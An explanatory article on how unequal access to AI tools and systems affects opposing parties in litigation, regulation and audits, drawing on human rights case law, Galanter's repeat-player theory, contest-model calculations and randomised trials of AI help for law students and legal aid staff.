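# Unequal access to AI between opposing parties in courts, regulation and audits

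## Opposing parties and the kinds of AI access they can lack

Courts, regulators and auditors often reach decisions through adversarial institutions, which are procedures that rely on opposing parties, or on one party checking another, to bring out facts and limit power. In a criminal trial, for example, a prosecutor accuses, a defence lawyer answers, and a judge or jury decides. Many people who work in these institutions now prepare their side with artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly language models, which are programs that produce text in answer to a request. They do not all have the same AI, and some cannot examine the AI their opponent uses.

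An adversarial process divides the search for evidence and arguments between opposing parties. Someone who both investigates and decides has little reason to keep looking once one explanation seems good enough, but a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to continue. Each side brings out what the other would leave out, and a neutral party who took no part in the search compares the results. The two sides duplicate much of each other's work, and each has a motive to mislead as well as to inform. The process also works only if both sides can search. If only one can, the judge receives a one-sided selection and may have no way to notice.

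In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), four business executives told the European Court of Human Rights about a mistake by prosecutors in another case arising from Iceland's financial crisis. They said the prosecutors had wrongly asserted that a bank made a loan without security, and that this came to light only when the defence finally got to search certain e-mails. The Icelandic government said that it could not elaborate on that case, which was still on appeal, but that the crucial point was that the defence there had asked for specific e-mail accounts. The account of the mistake is the executives' own, but such a mistake could have happened without anyone hiding anything. Icelandic law already obliged prosecutors to consider facts in the suspect's favour. But according to the Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025), a summary of its case law on fair criminal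 trials, such a duty is not enough to let prosecutors judge alone what is relevant, without further safeguards for the defence.

Unequal access to AI matters between four pairs of parties, of which prosecutor and defence are the most familiar. The prosecutor has the state's money and the police to support the case, but also has duties that no private litigant has, above all to hand over evidence that helps the accused. The parties to a civil lawsuit are formally equal, and each must give the other evidence at a stage called discovery, or disclosure in some countries. But one may be a company that goes to court every week and the other a self-represented (or pro se) litigant, a person without a lawyer.

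A regulator checks a firm and often takes the decision too, rather than competing with the firm for a verdict. The firm knows its own business and supplies much of the information. In Italy, the competition authority fined the company A. Menarini Diagnostics, and a court reviewed the fine only afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this sequence in 2011. An external auditor is a person or body outside an AI developer that checks its models or safety claims. These audits resemble court cases even less, because there is often no judge to turn to and the developer may decide how much of the model the auditor sees. A weaker party in court can at least point to a lost case, but when a regulator or an auditor misses something, there may be no event to show it.

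### How much equality the law promises

European human rights law sets a minimum standard called equality of arms, which requires that each party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The principle covers both civil and criminal cases. The closely related right to an adversarial hearing entitles the parties to see and comment on all the evidence and submissions meant to influence the court.

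A gap in legal help between opposing parties can be wide enough to violate the right to a fair trial, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), though the facts were extreme. McDonald's had sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet, and English law gave them no legal aid. The trial lasted 313 court days, with 130 witnesses and 40,000 pages of documents. By the British government's account, McDonald's had spent an estimated £10 million or more, while the campaigners had raised at least £40,000. Volunteer lawyers drafted the campaigners' first pleadings and appeared at a few hearings. The trial judge rephrased their questions to witnesses, and the appeal judges did legal research on their behalf. The Court held that this help could not replace sustained representation by an experienced lawyer.

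In the same judgment, however, the Court said that states need not use public money to secure "total equality of arms". Whether a party must have legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the person can represent themselves. The Court contrasted the campaigners with the journalist McVicar, whose earlier complaint had failed. McVicar had one main allegation to prove in a trial of about two weeks, and a specialist solicitor had acted for him before the trial and on appeal. States may also choose the remedy, such as paying for lawyers or simplifying the procedure.

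On this reasoning, a party has no complaint merely because its opponent has a stronger model. It would have to show that, given the stakes and the volume of documents in the case, the difference denied it a reasonable opportunity to make its argument. This test is hard to meet, and it depends on the proceedings as a whole rather than on which AI products each side had.

The European Court of Human Rights has already applied the principle to search software, in the Icelandic case. Prosecutors there had seized an estimated 20 million e-mails and used a program called Clearwell to find the ones they wanted. They put some 6,300 pages before the trial court. The executives complained that they could not run searches of their own. The Court saw no real inequality over the material that nobody had reviewed, because the prosecutors did not know what it contained either. It added that the defence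 should in principle have a say in the search criteria. But prosecutors alone had sorted through the documents that Clearwell had tagged, without supervision by a judge, and the Court said that refusing the defence a further search of those documents would in principle raise an issue under the Convention. The executives still lost on this point because they had never formally asked an Icelandic court for access or suggested keywords, and had not specified what they hoped to find.

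The Court's view of the unreviewed material depends on the prosecutors not knowing what was in it. An office with software that can summarise an entire collection no longer lacks that knowledge, so it is much harder to argue that the office "did not hold any advantage over the defence".

American constitutional law takes another route and guarantees a lawyer. Florida charged Clarence Earl Gideon with breaking into a poolroom, and the trial judge refused his request for a lawyer because state law provided one only in capital cases. Gideon defended himself, and the jury convicted him. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), Justice Black wrote that defendants who could not afford a lawyer could not be sure of a fair trial unless the state provided one. Part of his argument was that governments hire lawyers to prosecute and defendants with money hire lawyers to defend, so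 both evidently regard lawyers as necessities. Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial and won an acquittal. The theory of opposition predicts that outcome, though a single retrial cannot prove that the lawyer made the difference.

The Court extended the rule in 1972 to every case in which the defendant faces possible imprisonment. The rule covers only criminal prosecutions, so a tenant facing eviction, an immigrant facing deportation and a person sued for millions of dollars have no right to an appointed lawyer under *Gideon*. The rule also does not specify what resources the lawyer must have, and the quality of appointed defence varies greatly from state to state.

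The nearest American authority on equipment is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985). Ake, who faced the death penalty for murder, wanted a psychiatrist to support an insanity defence, and the trial court refused to appoint one. The Supreme Court held that the refusal had deprived him of one of the "basic tools of an adequate defense", and that the state must provide such help when the defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial (Groendyke, 2007). But the Court also noted that it had never required a state to buy a poor defendant everything that a wealthier one could afford. A defence lawyer with hundreds of hours of police video to review could argue that transcription software is now a basic tool, but the state could cite the same opinion to argue that a basic tool need not be as good as the prosecutor's.

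### Tool access and system access

A party can lack two kinds of access to AI. Tool access is the ability to use AI to prepare its own case. System access is the ability to examine an AI system that its opponent built or relies on. Opponents have access parity when they are comparable in tool access, system access or both.

A party can lack AI tools, or lack information about how an AI system used in its case works. The public defender's office in Miami-Dade County, Florida, gave 100 of its lawyers an AI research assistant called CoCounsel but could not afford licences for everyone, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), part of an atlas of AI in criminal justice. In Wisconsin, a court sentencing Eric Loomis received a high-risk score for him from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Loomis objected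 that he could not challenge the program's scientific validity because its workings were proprietary. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, subject to limits and written warnings.

Loomis needed to see inside COMPAS, which a CoCounsel licence would not have let him do, while a defender who cannot get through the video in a case file needs tools to review it. Money and training can supply tools, but access to an opponent's system usually takes an order, a contract or a statute that compels the opponent to provide it. European law already goes some way towards requiring such access. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a prosecution may breach equality of arms if it withholds the technical details behind an expert's report.

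A language model can help someone prepare a case by searching a large file, summarising testimony, drafting motions and questions for witnesses, and predicting how a court will rule. It can also cite and quote judgments that do not exist, because it generates plausible text and does not necessarily check it against a record of real cases.

A party needs several things to have such a tool in a useful form, and first it must be able to afford one. Lawyers cannot always pass the price on to clients. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, said in a July 2024 ethics opinion that a firm should normally treat a tool that works like office equipment as overhead, and that lawyers may bill only for the hours they actually work. Parties that both have AI may also differ in the quality of their models. One may use a free chatbot while the other uses a product connected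 to a database of case law. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that larger criminal defence firms and well-funded lawyers have bought products of the second kind.

A party also needs data for the tool to work on. The Icelandic executives had plenty of able lawyers but lacked the data. In the United States, one police officer's body camera records about seven hours of video a month, and a defender who receives the footage late, or in a format that the software cannot read, gains little from owning the software. Frequent litigants also build up records from past cases that a newcomer cannot match.

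The bar association expects lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of an AI tool's capabilities and limits, but as of March 2026 prosecutors, defenders and judges in the United States had no systematic AI training. The prosecutors' professional association does run an annual summit that offers training in AI and data analysis.

A party with every other kind of access to AI may still be unable to use it because it lacks permission or must protect confidential information. An employer may forbid a tool, and a judge may set conditions on its use. One federal judge in Northern California requires the lead trial lawyer to certify that AI-generated content is accurate, whereas the Illinois Supreme Court announced in 2024 that AI use by lawyers and litigants "should not be discouraged". Lawyers must also consider whether a provider could see or disclose what they type in, and get the client's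 informed consent before entering the client's information. The risk is greater for people without a lawyer, because the rules of privilege and work product, which protect legal advice and case preparation from disclosure to an opponent, may not cover their exchanges with a public chatbot.

Access to AI can hurt a party when the tool invents citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early example, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting judgments that ChatGPT had made up and then standing by them. A lawyer in a Texas case against Goodyear checked a filing with a second legal AI tool and still cited two cases that did not exist. In February 2026 a New York court entered judgment against a defendant because the defendant's lawyer had kept filing false citations produced with AI.

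Fake citations also burden the opposing party. When William Ferris, a self-represented litigant, sued Amazon in Mississippi and filed fake citations, the judge observed that such material "takes inordinately longer to respond to than to create" and ordered him to pay the costs the citations had caused Amazon. A large company can absorb that work while it waits for reimbursement, but it is doubtful that a tenant facing a landlord's careless lawyer could. These cases come from the Blavatnik School of Government's selection of notable rulings and include only errors that somebody caught. They show that the problem exists and affects professionals as well as amateurs, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, especially for models released since.

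Anyone who claims that unequal access to AI distorts these institutions therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether a gap exists between the opponents, and whether it is in access to tools or to systems. The second is whether the gap changes outcomes, such as verdicts, settlements, fines or the faults an auditor finds. If a defender has no licence for an AI tool, that shows a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap affected the verdict. The third is whether closing the gap helps. It might not if the weaker side cites judgments that its new tool invented, or if both sides file more documents for the same judge to read.

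## What models of legal contests predict

Scholars had theories of unequal contests long before language models existed, and some bear on whether a gap in AI access would change who wins. These theories predict what each party would do, given what it wants, knows and can spend. They can show the direction an effect should take and the conditions under which giving both parties equal tools would cancel it, but they can't measure its size in a real court.

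### Why repeat players come out ahead

The best-known theory, from Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), concerns experience rather than technology. It divides litigants into repeat players, such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, who go to court often and can plan across cases, and one-shotters, such as accident victims, divorcing spouses and most criminal defendants, who appear once. Galanter assumed that judges apply the same rules to everybody and that courts are too busy to try every case, so many disputes settle. The essay argued that repeat players still have nine advantages under those conditions.

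Some of a repeat player's advantages come from experience. It knows what tends to go wrong in a transaction, so it writes the form contract, demands the security deposit and keeps the records it will need later. It has expertise and ready access to specialists, so each new case costs little to start. It also gets to know the officials. In one court Galanter describes, the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two heavy users appeared each day, and tended to be more receptive to the creditor's story than to the debtor's, simply because the creditor was familiar.

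Repeat players have two more advantages in bargaining. A repeat player has a reputation to protect, so its opponents believe it when it refuses to raise an offer. It can also take more risk in each case. An insurer with thousands of claims can risk losing any one of them, while an injured person with a single claim may accept a poor offer to avoid ending up with nothing. Galanter noted that one-shotters have a bargaining advantage too. Someone who will never deal with the company again can threaten to fight without fear of reprisal, though this helps only if the company believes the threat.

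The remaining four advantages concern the rules. Repeat players can lobby for rules that favour them. They can also shape the rules in court, by settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting those that might set a good one. American car manufacturers did this when dealers sued them under a new statute. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its conduct for years. Experience also teaches repeat players which rules will matter in practice, so they can give way on those that are only symbolic. Finally, they can pay to make sure that people follow the rules they like. One-shotters often cannot, even after a legal victory. Detroit tenants gained new defences against eviction, such as a breach by the landlord, but raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords got everything they asked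 for in 97%.

An AI tool that anyone can afford would mainly reduce the advantage in expertise and start-up costs. It could also help with the problem in Detroit by telling tenants about defences they would otherwise never raise. But tenants who understand a lease still can't rewrite it, and good legal advice doesn't give them a bargaining reputation or many other cases to spread the risk across. Some advantages may even grow, because a company with thousands of old files can use the software to analyse them.

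Galanter doubted that lawyers would make contests between one-shotters and repeat players more equal, even though lawyers are repeat players themselves and people who have one do better. Repeat players buy more legal help, keep the same lawyers for longer and have more control over them. Lawyers for one-shotters have trouble finding clients and tend to process cases in bulk. Professional ethics also forbid them to sacrifice one client's case for the sake of the others, as an insurer does with its own cases. A chatbot that advises one person at a time has the same limitation, even if thousands of its other users have nearly identical disputes.

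On Galanter's account, more legal help for the "have-nots" would cut their costs and help them win more cases. They would still have to accept less because of delay and risk, and the extra lawsuits might lengthen the delay. Galanter thought that organising one-shotters into groups that can act as repeat players, through tenants' unions or class actions, would do more. Cheap AI looks much more like extra legal help than like a union, so the theory predicts a real but partial gain.

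Galanter called these conjectures speculative, though they fit the figures then available. In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, business and government plaintiffs won more often than individual plaintiffs, and settled and lost less often. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if businesses brought easier claims, as debt collectors often do.

### Cheaper legal work and private data

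Optimists reply that cheap tools help the weaker side most, because software that can draft a competent motion adds little to a firm with fifty lawyers but a lot to someone with none. Small practices could take on large ones, and claims too small to justify a lawyer's fee could become worth bringing. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell describes this hope but warns that few advanced tools work without customization, which could put them out of reach of smaller players. The review predates capable chatbots that anyone with a phone can use, so its warning now applies much less to research and drafting, though it still applies to tools that need private data.

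Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expected technology to unsettle the rules of litigation rather than replace lawyers and judges with robots. Their main argument is that technology changes how costs and information are distributed between the parties, and may change them in opposite directions. They predicted that software for searching documents would narrow the gap in costs, but thought that tools for legal analysis and for predicting outcomes could widen the gap in information. If so, a survey that found both sides paying less for legal work could miss the wider gap in information, which matters more.

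Even the fall in costs may favour one side. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or privileged, and software learns from the sample to sort the rest. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) reports the general view that this method, when lawyers use it well, finds as many relevant documents as human readers do, returns fewer irrelevant ones and costs a fraction as much. A judge can pass the saving to the requesting party by letting it ask for more documents. If the judge instead holds the request fixed, the party that owns the documents, usually a corporate defendant, keeps the money and can afford to hold out for a cheaper settlement.

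Engstrom and Engstrom are more pessimistic about tools that estimate the value of claims. Their main example is Colossus, a program that many large American car insurers have used since the 1990s. An insurance adjuster enters details of the injury, the treatment, the accident and the claimant's lawyer. The program converts these details into a points total, then uses data specific to the insurer to convert the total into a recommended settlement range. Some insurers required adjusters to get a supervisor's approval before going above the range. A review by the consulting firm McKinsey, which had helped the insurer Allstate introduce the program, found reductions of about 20% on the claims that Colossus evaluated.

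The 20% figure shows that Allstate paid less, but not how much of the reduction was unfair, since Colossus also made payments more consistent and probably caught some fraud. Critics allege that certain insurers left large settlements and verdicts out of the data, or reduced the program's values by 10 to 20%. An investigation by insurance regulators ended in 2010 when Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and change how it handled claims, but the regulators found "no systemic underpayment". Small jury awards help explain why claimants did not contest the lower payments. In 2005 the median award in a car accident case was about $17,000, which left a lawyer working for a share of the winnings with roughly $5,500, too little to justify taking many such cases to trial.

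A newer set of tools, which Walmart developed with a law firm and the technology company LegalMation, drafts court papers in employment and slip-and-fall cases and predicts each case's cost and outcome. LegalMation says its software cut the time one large firm spent on pleadings and initial discovery from six to eight hours per case to less than one. Engstrom and Engstrom consider the predictions more important, because a company that can tell strong claims from weak ones can settle the strong ones early and fight the weak ones to judgment. They call the result the "litigation of losers", in which judges see mostly weak claims and the awards they later use as benchmarks drift downward. This is Galanter's point about precedents, applied to companies with better forecasts.

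This strategy depends on data that only repeat players have. About half of claims by injured people with lawyers end before anyone files a lawsuit, and many of the rest end in a dismissal that does not show what the defendant paid. A claimant could buy the same prediction software as Walmart and still get a worse forecast from it. Equal access to these tools therefore has to include access to the data. Engstrom and Engstrom concede that one-shotters have some information. Their evidence comes from claims software and prediction tools that predate today's language models, so it supports the argument about data better than it supports any estimate of what current AI does.

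### A worked example

A small mathematical model helps to separate the effect of a better tool from the effects of money and motive. *The interaction of emotions and cost-shifting rules in civil litigation* (2022) describes contest theory as the standard tool for modelling litigation. At its centre is a formula that turns what each side spends into its chance of winning. A simple version is:

**chance that side i wins = aᵢxᵢ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)**

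Here x is a side's spending and a is how effective each dollar is, which a better AI tool increases. The numbers that follow illustrate how this formula behaves and are not based on court data.

If winning is worth $100,000 to each side, each will keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. Both then spend the same amount, equal to the stake multiplied by a₁a₂/(a₁ + a₂)², where a₁ and a₂ are the effectiveness of each side's dollars. With equal tools, each side spends a quarter of the stake, or $25,000. If one side's dollars are three times as effective as the other's, each spends three-sixteenths, or $18,750. Both spend less in the unequal contest because an extra dollar does less to change the chance of winning.

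In the table, side B is the disadvantaged side, and "the tool" makes each dollar worth three times as much.

| Situation | Side A spends | Side B spends | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tools | $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Only A has the tool | $18,750 | $18,750 | 25% |
| Both have the tool | $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| B has only $5,000; equal tools | $17,361 | $5,000 | 22% |
| B has only $5,000; only A has the tool | $11,243 | $5,000 | 13% |
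| B has only $5,000; only B has the tool | $23,730 | $5,000 | 39% |
| Winning is worth four times as much to A; equal tools | $64,000 | $16,000 | 20% |

When AI is the only difference between the parties, giving both the same tool removes the inequality. B's chance of winning falls from 50% to 25% when only A has the tool, and returns to 50% when B gets it too.

The result changes once B has little money. With $5,000 to spend, B wins about 22% of the time whether both sides have the tool or neither does, because the improvement appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels out. Giving both sides the tool therefore doesn't offset B's smaller budget, but it does keep B's chance from falling to 13%, as it would if A alone had the tool.

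A tool that only the poorer side, B, has would help it more, raising its chance of winning to 39%. The chance would be 46% if A kept its spending the same, but A responds by spending about $6,000 more. To make the contest even, B's tool would have to be five times as good as A's. A program that gave better AI to public defenders than to prosecutors might achieve something like this, but a product on open sale would not, because the richer side could buy it too.

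Unequal stakes have much the same effect. If winning is worth $400,000 to A and $100,000 to B, A spends four times as much and wins 80% of the time, whether neither side has the tool or both do. The car manufacturers were in A's position, since each ruling affected their future dealings with other dealers. In this model, a stake is the amount a party would pay to win, so a tenant who cares far more about a home than the landlord cares about one flat gains no advantage from that without money to spend.

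The optimists have a good answer to part of this. The cancellation occurs because the tool multiplies the value of everyone's dollars by the same number, and AI may not do that. Suppose an experienced legal team starts with an a of 3 and an inexperienced litigant with an a of 1. With equal stakes and enough money on both sides, the litigant wins 25% of the time. If AI triples both numbers, nothing changes. If it adds 2 to both instead, they become 5 and 3, and the litigant's chance rises to 37.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on something the formula can't determine, which is whether AI mostly substitutes for skill the weaker side lacks or mostly amplifies what the stronger side already has.

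In 1989 the economist Hirshleifer showed that a contest model's results can change significantly if success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. If the difference matters, giving both sides a tool that tripled the value of every dollar would also triple the gap between a party spending $17,000 and one spending $5,000. The poorer side's chances would then fall if neither side changed its spending. Nobody knows which formula best describes a given court, and a formula that suits some judicial systems may not suit others.

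### Why both sides buy

An arms race could start under the same numbers. With no tool on either side and equal budgets, each party expects to come away with $25,000, which is half of the $100,000 minus the $25,000 it spends. If only one party has the tool, it expects $56,250 and its opponent expects $6,250. Getting the tool therefore gains a party $31,250 if its opponent lacks it and $18,750 if its opponent already has it. If the tool costs $10,000, each party does better by buying it whatever the other does. Once both have bought it, their chances are back to 50% and each is $10,000 poorer than if neither had.

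The tool also doesn't make the lawsuit cheaper. Each side still spends $25,000 on its case but gets three times as much argument for the money. In this model, each party spends what it saves on trying to beat the other, whereas lawyers who expect AI to reduce the cost of litigation assume that the parties will keep the savings.

Engstrom and Engstrom similarly argue that tools which cut costs and sharpen information derive their value from "their exclusivity". If a judge makes one party share what its software produces, the software becomes less worth buying or developing. That is a loss to society if the software finds evidence that would otherwise stay hidden, but society loses little if the software only shifts the odds between the two parties.

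### Settlement when one side knows more

Most of these contests never reach a verdict, so AI may affect mainly settlement offers. For example, if a $100,000 claim has an even chance of success and a trial would cost each side a fixed $10,000, the plaintiff expects to net $40,000 at trial and should accept any settlement above that. The defendant expects to lose $60,000, including costs, and should pay any amount below that. If they split the difference, they settle at $50,000. If software reduces only the defendant's trial costs, to $2,000, the defendant will pay no more than $52,000 and the midpoint falls to $46,000. The plaintiff then receives $4,000 less, even though the claim is just as strong.

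Private information can cost the plaintiff much more. Suppose that half of all such claims are strong, with an 80% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The defendant's software can tell them apart, while the plaintiff knows only the average. A strong claim would cost the defendant $90,000 at trial, including legal costs, but the defendant offers only a little over $40,000. The plaintiff accepts because they still think the chances are even. A plaintiff who had the defendant's forecast would have refused anything under $70,000.

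A defendant facing a weak claim expects a trial to cost it only $30,000, so it refuses to settle for $40,000 and goes to court. Plaintiffs then win 20% of the cases that reach judgment, even though the average claim had a 50% chance of winning. This is a simple example of the litigation of losers. The win rate in published judgments is therefore a poor guide to how strong the original claims were.

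A plaintiff who knew how the defendant chose its cases would realise that the defendant offers $40,000 only on strong claims, and would hold out for more. A lawyer who handled hundreds of claims against the same company might notice this pattern, but someone with one claim has no other offers to compare. The private forecast is therefore most useful against people with a single claim, whom Galanter called one-shotters.

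Defendants may also choose to share what they know. Engstrom and Engstrom point out that a party with private information sometimes gains by revealing it, because this avoids a costly trial. In the example, the defendant would want to show a plaintiff that a claim was weak, since the two could then settle for between $10,000 and $30,000. It has no such reason to show that a claim is strong. Voluntary sharing would therefore prevent some wasteful trials but do little for the plaintiffs who are losing the most.

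### What the models leave out

The basic formula does not account for which side is right, so economists often give extra weight to the side with the better case. A party whose case is three times as strong as its opponent's wins 75% of the time when both have equal tools. If only the opponent has a tool that makes each dollar it spends three times as effective, that chance drops to 50%, and the court no longer favours the better case. Giving both sides the tool restores the 75%. Under a merits-based argument for equal access, the parties can have unequal chances of winning, as long as the quality of their software does not decide the case.

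The models also leave out AI errors. In these models, AI makes each dollar spent on litigation more effective, and each side knows by how much. Both assumptions fail when AI invents citations, because a litigant may pay for a tool that lowers the chance of winning and not find out until the opponent replies.

The formula assumes that the judge can read everything the parties submit, however much there is. If both sides produce three times as much argument, a real judge has to skim, delay the decision or hire help. Each party's chance of winning might stay the same while the decisions got worse. Galanter's worry about delay also applies here, because a long wait hurts a person who needs the money more than it hurts a company that is holding on to it.

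The formula also fits civil lawsuits over money better than it fits criminal cases or audits. A prosecutor doesn't keep the winnings, and a defendant facing prison can't easily express the loss in money. If an AI developer denies an auditor access to its model, the auditor can't get it by spending more. The calculations here apply to tool access and hardly at all to system access.

Testing such a model is hard because the cases that reach trial are not typical. Katz, who published an early model of litigation spending in 1988, warned that anyone using it to explain real patterns must allow for systematic differences between cases that go to trial and those that do not. AI could change both which cases reach trial and the odds of winning them. If plaintiffs' win rate fell, defendants might have become better at winning trials, or better at settling the claims they would have lost.

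The calculation leaves out people who never file a claim. In the example where only one side had the tool and both had enough money, the weaker party expected to come away with $6,250. If finding the right court, filling in the forms and taking time off work cost more than that, this person would do better not to file. Galanter suggested that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up. AI that made it easier to start a case could matter a great deal even if it didn't change the odds in court, which is why Shah and Levy have modelled who files. But some people have no claim to bring, because the contract they signed or the rules their opponent lobbied for already settled the matter. *A Classic at 25*, a later reassessment of Galanter's essay, argued that success in court explains relatively little of why the "haves" do so well in life.

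## Experiments that give people or agents unequal AI

In the contest formula, an unskilled litigant gains nothing if an AI tool multiplies both sides' skill by the same factor, but partly catches up if it adds the same amount to each side's skill. Randomised trials can help show which happens. Researchers give AI to randomly chosen people and compare their work with that of people without it, so the result does not depend on what kind of lawyer chooses to buy the tool.

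### Law students with and without AI

The earliest trials used GPT-4, the strongest model available in 2023 but far weaker than today's. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. It raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class benefited, while those at the top gained nothing and may have done worse.

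Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 on realistic legal tasks because exams are a poor stand-in for legal practice. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota drafted a complaint for a federal lawsuit, a contract with a house painter, a section of an employee handbook and a memo advising a client about a warning label. Each student used GPT-4 for two of the tasks and no AI for the other two. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. With GPT-4, average grades on the four tasks changed by +0.17, +0.24, +0.07 and −0.07, in that order, on a four-point scale, so the effect on quality was small and inconsistent. The effect on speed was much clearer, with students finishing between 12% and 32% faster.

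On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the students who scored lowest without it improved most. Slow and fast students saved about the same amount of time. The quality result resembles the version of the formula in which AI adds to everyone's skill, which favours the weaker party, while the speed result favours neither party. The trial was small, the students timed themselves, and the researchers replaced 22 participants who dropped out.

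In the next large trial, AI improved the quality of the work much more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two products from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, works through a problem before it answers. vLex's Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each of the 127 students, who came from two universities, did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

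Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of the students' work on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) puts the gains at roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The gains came in work related to litigation, such as analysing a complaint, but neither tool improved the students' drafts of a non-disclosure agreement. The published article reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the tasks.

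This trial also compares people who have different AI, which is closer to a dispute between two well-equipped opponents. Students using o1-preview produced better work overall, with deeper legal analysis on three of the tasks. But LawNext reports 11 hallucinations (invented facts or sources) in the o1-preview work and only three in the Vincent AI work. A litigant whose judge punishes false citations might reasonably prefer Vincent AI, even if the resulting memo is weaker. Legal products have since begun to combine the two methods, so today's buyers may not face the same choice.

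Both trials show that AI can narrow differences between law students, but in different respects. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, Vincent AI increased speed most for lower-skilled students and had more modest effects on quality. In the 2023 trial, weaker students caught up in quality instead.

Four Minnesota professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, published a newer trial in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year students wrote a memo summarising the law from a packet of materials. They then answered questions about the materials without looking at them, applied the law to a set of facts, and revised the result. One group used AI for both the summary and the revision, while the other used it only for the revision. AI improved the summaries by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*.

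Students who relied on AI at the start did better than the others when both groups later applied the law without it. The professors had expected the early users to understand the law less well. The advantage of preparing with AI may therefore last into settings where nobody can use it, such as a hearing, although the experiment tested only written work. If so, banning AI from the courtroom would not remove the advantage of the side that prepared with it.

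At the revision stage, weak drafts improved and some strong ones got worse. Every student used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much of this convergence AI caused. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because a draft that earns a very high mark has usually had some luck as well as merit, and its next version tends to score closer to the average. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may also have affected the revisions (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

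The weaker participants in all these trials were still law students. The University of Minnesota's law school ranks among the top twenty in the United States, and even its least successful students know the purpose of a complaint. In the 2023 trial, they also watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4 before they started. A tenant without a lawyer may not know which facts matter or how to tell that a cited judgment is false. Trials on students can't show whether AI would help such a person far more than it helps a student, because there is more to add, or far less, because the tenant can't check what it produces.

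### Training for legal aid staff

Legal aid lawyers represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, so studying them is a better test of whether AI could help the weaker side. In the field study *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025), 91 people received paid AI tools for one or two months, and 90% said afterwards that they had become more productive. Everyone received the tools, so there was no comparison group, and the figure measures opinion rather than the number of clients who got help.

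In the randomised part of the study, some participants also received what Chien and Kim called "concierge" support, which included examples from colleagues, office hours and help with problems. Among them, 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62% of those who had only the tools, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*. People who have received friendly help may answer a survey more favourably, so the true difference in their work could be smaller than 26 percentage points. Even so, the result suggests that counting licences is a poor way to measure access to the tools. The public defender's office in Miami-Dade could buy CoCounsel for every lawyer and still get much less from it than a prosecutor's office with a good trainer.

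Chien and Kim suggested a national help desk for legal aid organisations and urged companies to give these organisations the tools for free. They also argued that tools legal aid lawyers design themselves could help many more people than giving each lawyer a chatbot would. A chatbot makes a lawyer faster, but most low-income Americans with a civil legal problem never reach a lawyer.

A related trial in Los Angeles gave a chatbot to caseworkers who help people with public benefits such as Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot raised the accuracy of their answers by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Measured accuracy is stronger evidence than self-reported productivity, and here both suggest that helpers with limited expertise can gain a lot from AI. The evaluation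 also included a 14-week pilot in real offices, and noted that usage tended to decline and that successful adoption needed continuing support.

### Giving the AI to the court

A court could use AI to check the stronger party's case instead of giving AI to the weaker party. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment after checking the paperwork. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court. When they don't, there is no opposing party to point out a missing document, and the court's lawyers have an average of four minutes to check each case.

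The researchers worked with judges and court lawyers to build an assistant based on language models. It checks seven requirements, including whether the company suing can show that it owns the debt and whether it sued in time. For each one, it gives a recommendation and highlights the relevant passages in the filings so that a person can check them before deciding.

In a controlled trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the AI assistant. Averaged across requirements, those who had it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. It helped most with requirements that meant searching through many pages, where it cut errors by up to 62%. Worledge and colleagues consider the test conservative because the students had more time than court staff normally do. However, the students were less experienced than the lawyers who normally do this work, and experienced reviewers might make fewer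 errors for the assistant to prevent.

How such a tool presents its findings can matter as much as the model behind it. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which AI that highlighted passages in a complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same kind of document improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights send readers back to the evidence, whereas readers given a summary may feel obliged to check it against the whole document or may just trust it.

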